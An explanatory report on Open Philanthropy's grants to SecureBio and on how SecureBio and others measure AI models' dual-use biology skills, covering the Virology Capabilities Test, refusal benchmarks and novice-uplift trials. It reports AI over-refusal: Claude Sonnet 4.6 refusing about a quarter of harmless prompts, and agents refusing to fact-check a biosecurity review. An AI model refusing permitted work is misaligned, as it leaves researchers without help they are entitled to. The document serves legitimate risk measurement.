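# Open Philanthropy's grants to SecureBio and the measurement of AI-enabled biological risk

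## SecureBio and the grants it received

SecureBio is a nonprofit research organisation that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, whether natural or engineered. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded it in 2022. One of its two divisions, SecureBio Detection, looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The other, SecureBio AI, measures how far AI models could help someone misuse biology.

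Open Philanthropy has been among SecureBio's main funders since 2022. The grantmaker, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grants to SecureBio whose amounts are known total about $9.48 million. Only about $55,500 of that was explicitly for AI-related purposes, so the share of SecureBio's AI work that the money supported is much harder to establish than the total.

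### Origins and structure

Esvelt invented the CRISPR gene drive, an engineered genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. According to *Call notes with SecureBio*, the donor-advice group SoGive's record of a January 2024 conversation with two SecureBio managers, Esvelt then began to worry that the world was poorly prepared for biological threats that grow exponentially. SecureBio describes its approach as "delay, detect, and defend". Delaying means keeping dangerous genomes and materials out of reach, for instance by screening orders for custom DNA. Detecting means noticing an outbreak early, even when nobody knows what to look for. Defending means physically blocking infection with better protective equipment or ultraviolet light that neutralises airborne pathogens.

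The DNA-screening project, SecureDNA, has since become an independent Swiss foundation, and SecureBio no longer actively works on physical defences. According to the *SecureBio* entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Esvelt stepped back from the board in September 2024, and Ben Mueller, until then chief operating officer, became executive director.

The detection work began in 2021, before SecureBio existed, as the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a project of Esvelt's research group at MIT. It moved to SecureBio in phases. The project's main method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting specific organisms. In March 2026 SecureBio renamed the project SecureBio Detection, partly because new contacts kept asking how the observatory and SecureBio were related.

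SecureBio AI started later, without a grant for AI work. In a July 2026 post written with the division's departing director, Seth Donoughe (Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*), Mueller called it a "bootstrapped initiative" that answered demand from AI companies, which wanted to know what their models could do in biology. Mueller met Donoughe, then a postdoctoral biologist, in February 2024 and brought him in to lead the work. Jasper Götting, a virologist, joined that spring to co-lead the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark, or fixed set of questions used to score and compare AI models. Its 322 questions are about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. The AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*), and Götting took over as director in July 2026.

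### Why a pandemic funder turned to language models

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme is several years older than the current generation of AI models. By March 2026 it had made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to a copy of the programme's page kept by Longterm Wiki. The programme is mainly concerned with engineered pathogens, which is why language models are relevant to its work.

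SecureBio argues that a person who wants to cause harm needs blueprints, materials and know-how. Governments and companies can partly restrict the first two by limiting the spread of dangerous genomes and screening DNA orders. Know-how has mostly been hard to get because it takes years of laboratory training. A model that could guide a less experienced person through a failing experiment would weaken that barrier, and DNA screening doesn't directly address this risk. Coefficient Giving raised the same concern in an April 2026 call for proposals, warning that AI could "lower barriers for bad actors" seeking new biological weapons.

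This was a forecast when the work began. In the January 2024 call, SecureBio's managers told SoGive that AI was not yet likely to be a source of new pandemic risk. The early argument for funding tests was that somebody should measure the trend before it became dangerous. The same reasoning explains why one funder would back both of SecureBio's divisions. If measurement and restriction fail, an early-warning system that analyzes whatever is in the wastewater still works, regardless of who made the pathogen or which tools they used.

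### The grants

The table lists the grants whose amounts are known. General support means money that the recipient may spend on any of its work.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,420,937 over three years | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| August 2023 | $570,000 (first listed at $340,000) | Pathogen early-warning project | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
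| November 2024 | $4,000,000 over three years | General support | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| February 2025 | $3,430,000 | Nucleic Acid Observatory | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| March 2025 | $37,000 | Scoring groups of experts on the VCT | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| March 2025 | $18,550 ($18,548 in the grants database) | Public dashboard of AI models' biology scores | Potential risks from advanced AI |

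Open Philanthropy described the 2022 grant in a single sentence that does not mention AI. The 2023 grant went to a project led by Jeff Kaufman, who now heads the detection work, and Open Philanthropy raised it by $230,000 in October 2024. Open Philanthropy made the largest award a month later. *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) explains that award only by saying that SecureBio develops technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics.

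The observatory grant has a more detailed budget. About $3.03 million was for scaling up wastewater sequencing to three large runs a week, $350,000 was for better laboratory methods and other detection opportunities, and $50,000 was reserved for a rapid response if the data turned up something seriously concerning. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) lists the same award among the foundation's own grants, because Open Philanthropy usually recommends grants and Good Ventures pays for them. The table uses the two funders' dates. Longterm Wiki incorrectly dates both this grant and the general-support grant to 2023.

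The two small grants of March 2025 came from a different part of Open Philanthropy, which works on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) explains that the larger grant was made because SecureBio had compared AI models with virologists working alone, and a team of experts is a different and possibly harder standard to beat. The other grant paid for a website that tracks leading models' scores on biology tests. Open Philanthropy seems to have funded small additions to existing benchmarks fairly regularly at the time. The same part of its database lists $70,000 to the research group Epoch AI for improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

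### How much of the money was for AI

The six grants total $9,476,487. The 2023 and February 2025 grants, both for detection, account for exactly $4 million, or 42%. The 2022 research grant and the general support account for $5.42 million, or 57%. The two grants for AI measurement total about $55,500, or 0.6%. SecureBio told SoGive in January 2024 that its AI work cost $700,000 per six months. At that rate, $55,500 would cover about two weeks of work.

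The 0.6% figure is a minimum. SecureBio could spend the $4 million of general support on AI researchers, sequencing or accounting, and it has not published a breakdown. The 2022 grant may also have paid for some AI work, since a language model that helps with virology fits fairly easily under "risks from advanced biotechnology". If SecureBio had put all of both grants into AI, the share would be 58%. The true share is between these two figures, and public information does not narrow the range much.

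Spread evenly over three years, the $4 million in general support is $1.33 million a year. The AI work cost about $1.4 million a year at the start of 2024, before the team tripled, so the general support would not quite have covered it even at that size, had all of it gone to AI. The 2022 grant comes to about $474,000 a year, roughly a third of what the AI work cost. In January 2024 SecureBio was paying for AI from core funds, which it expected to last for that purpose until March or April. Unless SecureBio spent the 2022 grant well ahead of schedule, other donors must have paid for most of the early AI work.

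The table may also be missing a grant. In their review of the AI team's 2025, Mueller and Donoughe write that the team secured "a multi-year Coefficient Giving grant" that allowed longer planning, more technical investment and hiring. They don't give the amount or date. It could be the three-year general support grant of November 2024, which would have begun to pay for staff in 2025. It could equally be a new grant, possibly for AI alone, in which case the 0.6% would be badly out of date. No public source appears to settle the matter.

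SecureBio's detection work seems to have received a further grant. In an August 2025 hiring notice, the NAO said that recent Open Philanthropy funding would let it take on early warning "from end to end", meaning that it would also try to ensure that a detection led to an effective response. That is a wider task than the February grant describes. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter that collects reports from biosecurity organisations, reported that the NAO had received "a major grant" and that Open Philanthropy had expanded its funding of SecureBio to speed up an early-warning system. It gives no figure for either. All three statements may refer to the February grant, but the timing and the new purpose make a separate grant more likely.

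So $9.48 million is probably an underestimate. A large unlisted grant for detection would lower the share earmarked for AI to below 0.6%, while an unlisted grant for AI would raise it, perhaps by a lot. No grant awarded in 2026 has been found, although in August of that year SecureBio still named Coefficient Giving first among the supporters of its detection work, in a post announcing a larger grant from the OpenAI Foundation.

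### Who paid for the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio AI developed its best-known product, the VCT, with support from the Frontier Model Forum rather than from an Open Philanthropy grant for that purpose. The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states in its June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, that it gave this support through the AI Safety Fund. In the post with Donoughe, Mueller also thanked the Forum for its "generous support" in building the test. Neither source gives the amount.

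The AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023, is a pool of just over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists its backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy is not on that list. Some of the money for the VCT therefore came from a fund backed by companies whose models the test measures. The money reached SecureBio through the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit that ran the fund until the institute announced its own closure in June 2025.

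The timing fits this account. SecureBio expected its core funding for AI work to run out in March or April 2024. The AI Safety Fund made its first round of grants that April, and Götting arrived in the spring to co-lead the test. Open Philanthropy's general support followed in November 2024. SecureBio published the VCT results in April 2025, so the general support could have paid for at most about the last five months of the project. The $37,000 for scoring groups of experts came in March 2025, when the test already existed.

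The AI Safety Fund therefore deserves the main credit for the VCT as a test. Open Philanthropy can claim credit for the comparison with groups of experts, a much smaller follow-up study. It also contributed to the test itself by helping to keep SecureBio running, though the size of that contribution is hard to estimate. An organisation that builds a benchmark needs managers, accounts and continuity between projects, and restricted project money seldom pays for all of that. But the AI work was unusually easy to stop and restart. SecureBio told SoGive that contractors staffed it, and that it could slow the work from April 2024 and expand it again when funding returned. This suggests that without Open Philanthropy the AI programme might have been smaller or later, but not that it would never have existed, especially as AI companies were asking for it.

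SecureBio's managers told SoGive that AI was the area where an extra donation would add the most. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, were doing similar work, but SecureBio thought that neither had the same focus on threats that spread exponentially, and that in-house teams at AI companies faced too much internal friction to fill the gap. SecureBio was seeking donations, so it had an interest in making this argument. It did, however, say explicitly at the time that the AI work needed new money, and the AI Safety Fund is the first funder known to have paid for a specific part of that work.

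The Fund has since awarded SecureBio another grant, this time to test AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed SecureBio among 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. By then the AI team also had income from licences, company evaluations and government contracts, so any one philanthropic grant probably accounts for a smaller share of its newer tests than of the VCT.

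## The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The test measures whether a model can give the kind of help a virologist would otherwise get from an experienced colleague, such as working out why an experiment failed. Many earlier biology benchmarks resembled written exams and mostly tested recall. Laboratory work also depends on interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, and on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn by doing and seldom write down.

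### How SecureBio built the test

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 working virologists submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and on average they had almost six. The team recruited many of them at a virology conference because it had found the project hard to explain in a cold email. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio removed those they got right. The remaining 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only, each describe an experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do next.

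The test covers virology methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Leaving out the hazardous material makes the test safer to share, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. But the omission also makes the score an indirect measure of danger. Researchers use every technique in the test daily for beneficial work, and SecureBio infers that a model able to troubleshoot these methods could also troubleshoot more worrying ones.

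To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio gave each virologist a set of questions matched to their stated areas of expertise and let them use the internet. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published with the results, adds that nobody received a question they had helped to write or review. The matching favours the humans, since each virologist answers questions only in their own areas while a model has to cover the whole field.

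### How the scoring works

The VCT can be run with open-ended answers, but SecureBio recommends a format in which each question has four to ten statements. To get any credit for a question, the model or person must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. The AI company Reflection, which ran a newer version of the test on its own model, defines the score in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) as the share of questions on which the selected statements exactly match the correct ones.

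This rule makes scores look low and differences look large. Suppose a question has five statements, and getting one right has no bearing on the others. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). At 85% per statement, this rises to about 44%, so an improvement of 11 percentage points on single statements doubles the score. Random guessing would give about 3%.

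In this illustration, an expert who scores 22% is right about three statements in four, so the score doesn't mean that the expert is wrong about 78% of virology. In practice, the statements within a question are probably not independent, because somebody who misreads the photograph is likely to get several of them wrong. In that case, a score of 22% would correspond to somewhat less than 74% accuracy per statement.

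### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions matched to each expert. An earlier model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also beat the median virologist. It was released in February 2024, about 14 months before the test showed this.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test, as only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In the newest figures, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the highest score in the chart. The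 last column of the table applies the five-statement illustration to each score.

| Model | VCT score | Share of experts outperformed | Accuracy per statement in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (average) | 22.1% | – | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | 82% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | 100% | 88% |
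| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 58% | – | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (pre-release) | about 61% | – | 91% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra score comes from a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer. The score therefore measures what the model can do when it answers. A member of the public using the released product, with its safeguards on, may get less help.

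Safeguards of that kind are harder to maintain on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these models are not far behind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 of them on the text-only questions of the test's second version. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, and Reflection's own Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. These figures exclude the questions with images, so they can't be compared directly with the 61%.

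A broader comparison suggests that the VCT was unusually good at measuring progress. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), Justen tested 27 models from the previous three years on eight biology benchmarks, including the text-only part of the VCT. The best score on that part rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. Without any software tools, top models also passed the expert baselines on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and on CloningScenarios, which tests multi-step DNA cloning. Scores on three of the other benchmarks had levelled off near the top, so those benchmarks could no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones.

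### One expert or several

Comparing models with individual virologists is a weakness of the test, because few people troubleshoot a difficult experiment without showing the picture to colleagues. SecureBio thinks that models do well because their training data contain the views of a great many specialists, a form of "the wisdom of the crowd". If so, the weakness is more serious, because the test compares the combined knowledge of many specialists with the knowledge of one, and scores both against answers that a few virologists agreed on.

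The $37,000 study of expert groups that Open Philanthropy funded was meant to correct this. In the five-statement illustration, if three virologists voted on each statement, each was right 74% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 83% of the time. The group would score 40%, close to o3. Five virologists would score about 54%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below GPT-6.2 Astra. Real colleagues have similar training and make some of the same mistakes, so they would gain less from voting, though they might gain something from discussion. A small group would quite possibly have matched the best models of early 2025.

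SecureBio does not appear to have published the results of the study. Its December 2026 chart still shows a single expert baseline, now 21.6%, and no score for groups. The grant was small, but it addressed what was probably the most important gap in the original comparison. Without the results, "better than experts" can only mean better than experts working alone.

### How far the score can be trusted

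The expert baseline also depends on how hard the experts tried. SecureBio's summary of the results doesn't give the time they spent on each question, and under all-or-nothing scoring, one hasty mistake loses the whole question. If more effort had raised the virologists' accuracy per statement from 74% to 79%, their score in the illustration would have been 31%, which removes about two-fifths of o3's lead. To reach GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%, they would have needed about 91% accuracy per statement, or roughly a third as many mistakes. Low effort could explain part of the gap in 2025, but it is unlikely to explain all of the current gap with GPT-6.2 Astra.

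Donoughe offers a different reason for the low human scores. In SecureBio's experience, scientists overestimate both their own abilities and how much they agree on topics that seem uncontroversial. This would explain why the 22.1% surprised the team. But it also casts some doubt on the answer keys, which depend on agreement among a few specialists. SecureBio noticed a few cases in 2025 where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and said this had made it think about how to measure progress where experts are no longer a reliable standard.

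Each expert also answered only part of the test. A score from a small set of questions depends a good deal on luck, so the percentiles are less precise than they look. SecureBio acknowledges the partial sets in its GPT-5.5 assessment. On a different benchmark in that assessment, the one expert who beat the model had answered only two questions. On the VCT, though, luck should have lifted a few virologists well above their usual level, and GPT-5.5 outperformed them too.

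The question format raises more serious doubts. An expert has already picked out the relevant facts and possible answers that each question gives the model, but a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention. The test also allows only one exchange, which is why SecureBio's Bryce Cai called it "pretty limited" in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. That restriction could make models look worse than they are, since a real user can report back and ask again.

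Multiple-choice questions can also contain accidental clues, for instance in how the wrong statements are worded. To address this, SecureBio released a second version in July 2026, VCT-v2, with 279 questions designed to be more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that such clues didn't contribute much to its original score, unless the new questions are easier in other ways.

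Justen measures a model's progress as the share of the gap between the expert score and a perfect score that it has closed. By that measure, o3 had closed 28% of the gap on the full VCT, and GPT-6.2 Astra has closed about half. It is unclear how much of the remaining half models can close, because some of their "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. The test is already too easy to compare the leading models with people, since no expert in the sample scores higher than they do. SecureBio uses its public dashboard partly to detect when its benchmarks reach this point. For models beyond expert level, Donoughe proposes asking them to predict the results of new experiments, so that nobody has to know the answer in advance.

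### Whether a high score means danger

A commentary in AI Frontiers makes the strongest claim for the score. It treats the VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful virology skills, and argues that the risk depends on how many people have those skills, whether any of them want to use a pathogen as a weapon, and how much harm an attack would do. Only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes. If AI models gave the same skills to hundreds of millions of users, the commentary argues, the probability of a deliberate release would rise "by orders of magnitude".

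The VCT alone cannot support this argument, because access to a good adviser does not give someone the adviser's skills. A person would still have to obtain materials, carry out the work by hand and notice when something had gone wrong. SecureBio is more careful, and says that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se". The score is good evidence that expert troubleshooting advice is no longer scarce. That removes one obstacle, but the resulting danger depends on how much the others matter.

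SecureBio partly accepts the objection that only someone with a fair amount of expertise could ask such detailed questions. But it replies that beginners can get far enough to become stuck by using tutorials, manuals and the models themselves, and that the VCT covers problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced help. This is plausible, but the VCT can't show how beginners learn because it doesn't involve any. Even among professionals, good advice from models had not yet changed much in 2025. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they were not using language models in their work.

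## Broader tests and studies of people using AI

The VCT covers one branch of biology, allows a single exchange and involves no beginners. SecureBio has since built tests of other subjects and abilities, including whether a model can carry out a technical task itself and whether it refuses dangerous requests. Researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere have also directly measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone.

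### Other tests of knowledge

SecureBio modelled two text-only benchmarks on the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that the VCT leaves out but any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on a few human viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse, so it is more directly relevant to biological risk.

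World-Class Biology (WCB) consists of 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes an answer, and SecureBio grades it against a list of points that it must contain and points that it must not. Because the questions aren't multiple choice, the model can't use the wording of the options as clues.

The expert scores in the table below come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. The same conditions applied to the VCT, so its virologists are less likely to have scored badly because they were rushed.

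| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5 (pre-release, April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 32.5% | 56.2% | about 60% | lower |
| HPCT | 31.0% | 64.7% | – | slightly higher |
| WCB | – | 53.2% | 68% | lower |

SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on WCB, which implies a score of 59% for GPT-5.5. The score measured in April was 53.2%, but that was for a pre-release version, which may explain the difference. Progress on these tests is less regular than on the VCT. GPT-5.5 scored below the older GPT-5.2 Pro on WCB, and SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in biological ability in GPT-6.2 Astra.

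### How refusals distort the scores

Some of this irregularity comes from refusals. SecureBio usually leaves refused questions out, so the score covers only the questions the model answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers can make a model that refuses often appear to know less than it does. A model that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 7 right would score 70% by the first method and 7% by the second.

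SecureBio reported in April 2026, for example, that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT and still scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest. This result doesn't show how the model would have done on the questions it refused. They might be the hardest, in which case the corrected score is too high, or they might be ones the model could have answered well.

Refusals are also hard to count. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution. On one task it declined in every run but still earned points. A score that excludes those runs leaves out help the model gave.

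The cleanest remedy is to test a version with neither trained refusals nor filters, which SecureBio calls "railfree". OpenAI supplied such versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A separate test must then measure how much of their ability an ordinary user could draw on.

### Tests in which the model does the work

SecureBio has three main agentic benchmarks, or tests of AI agents. The first, ABC-Bench, has one task on designing DNA fragments that join into a longer viral sequence, one on the screening of DNA orders, and one on programming a laboratory robot to join fragments. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median PhD biologist on all three. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the fragments perfectly in every run, and two other models wrote perfect robot code in every run. On an advanced version of the screening task,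 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% with its safeguards removed, while versions with OpenAI's normal safeguards refused every request.

All three tasks require programming in Python, and SecureBio found that models outdid the biologists most consistently at coding, so part of the models' lead comes from programming skill. But the robot code also worked on a real robot. In June 2025 SecureBio had OpenAI's o4-mini-high direct one, with a human assistant who sent it webcam photographs and error messages. All three runs produced the correct DNA, which SecureBio confirmed by sequencing.

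ABLE tests whether a model can use specialised biological AI tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold3, in nine tasks from one protein-design project. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *2025 in Review* that agents used the tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over many steps. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on every ABLE task it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning. SecureBio's April report had human scores for only three of the nine tasks, so most ABLE results show only how models compare with each other.

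In ReproBAIT, an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions reached 82% of the original tools' published performance on average. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so at least one of its copies outperformed the original. Withholding a risky tool gives less protection if an agent can rebuild it from the paper.

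### Measuring refusals with BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model refuses to help with harmful projects, which makes it less dangerous, and how often it refuses to help with harmless ones, which makes it less useful. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. A model should refuse 398 of these when they come from the general public. Of those, 249 concern information that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern legitimate but exploitable research, which developers might open to verified scientists. The model should answer the other 144, many of which are deliberately similar to prompts it should refuse.

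Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times each. Three other models usually judged by majority vote whether a reply contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates for the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistakes were concentrated among borderline prompts, which asked harmless questions about alarming-sounding topics.

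Researchers do run into this problem. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, asked a group of AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity testing. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reports that nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner eventually did the checking by hand.

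GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the dangerous prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones. The most cautious models refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts. Refusal rates need a date because developers change a model's safeguards without changing its name. Between May and July 2026, the refusal rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 28 percentage points and that of GPT-5.5 fell by 15, while that of Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%.

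SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that no open-weight model in the study refused as many as half of the dangerous prompts. It argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Reflection's open-weight Beam later did somewhat better, refusing 64.6%, the second-highest rate among 13 models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026. Its rate was about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it.

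BioTIER has two limits that matter for judging risk. It records whether a model gives the requested information, but not whether that information is correct or complete. Its prompts request the information directly, and SecureBio has not yet added tests of how well refusals withstand a user's attempts to overcome them.

### What scientists learn from talking to the models

SecureBio's biologists also question models freely before release. Three scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5. They found that it would discuss dangerous topics in general terms but usually withheld practical detail. They judged that this probably limits how much the model can help a novice, but that an experienced person might still benefit from its advice on which direction to take.

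They also found that the model, when given a set of samples and a research aim, proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. That study had not been published, so the model can't have copied the plan from it. A fixed set of questions would have been unlikely to produce this finding.

After similar conversations with the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio concluded that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, because no comparable group of experts attempted the same work without the model.

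### The public dashboard

In June 2026 SecureBio put its scores on a public dashboard. SecureBio says the dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies on over a dozen measures, all run with the same settings. SecureBio also combines results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using a method developed by Epoch AI. The method gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, then adjusts them all until the gaps between ability and difficulty best predict the actual results. This puts models that took different tests on one scale. However, a single number hides mixed results such as those of GPT-6.2 Astra, which improved on the HPCT but did worse on the MBCT.

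Open Philanthropy probably made one of its two small grants for this dashboard. The purpose matches, and Cai showed an audience a dashboard of this kind that SecureBio had "been developing". But the launch announcement doesn't name a funder, and the grant may have paid only for an early version.

### From chatbots to controlled studies

Esvelt's group at MIT ran two early studies of how AI models could help people without expertise. In 2023 Soice and colleagues had students with no scientific training question chatbots for an hour about how someone might cause a pandemic, and the students got a good deal of relevant information. Later that year Gopal and colleagues, including Esvelt and Mueller, found that an open-weight model gave much more help once they had removed its safeguards. Critics objected that neither study had a comparison group using only the internet. Without one, the studies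 could not show that people would have struggled to find the same dangerous information elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues included that comparison. The company Scale AI led the study, but seven of the 19 authors worked at SecureBio and at least five of the eight benchmarks were SecureBio's. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with AI models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

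Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study's abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. Novices with AI also beat the experts on the HPCT, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but not on the MBCT.

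The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On the MBCT, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The participants must therefore have rejected many correct answers or failed to get them from the models. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions, on which people with AI beat every model. That result is doubtful because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online.

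The written results also depend on ten people, most of them staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. They had little reason to cheat, but they may also have had little incentive to keep trying when they had only a search engine. Low effort in the internet-only condition would exaggerate the benefit of AI, though it is unlikely to explain the whole gap on the VCT, where the internet-only score was barely above chance.

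### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether the benefit seen in these computer-based studies carried over to a physical laboratory. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Participants worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to identify the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study.

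The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on single tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group.

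Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a substantial one.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But it could probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the computer study. Had AI multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16 here too, about 17 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. Sample size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the studies.

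### Why the two studies disagree

Manual skill is part of the explanation. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense for techniques that people learn by watching. The novices also had to notice and describe what had gone wrong, whereas benchmark questions already include that description. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. Yet participants who used AI more did no better in cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

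The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't catch. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. A long procedure can fail at its hardest step no matter how much help people get with the other steps, which would explain why the AI group got further but didn't finish more often.

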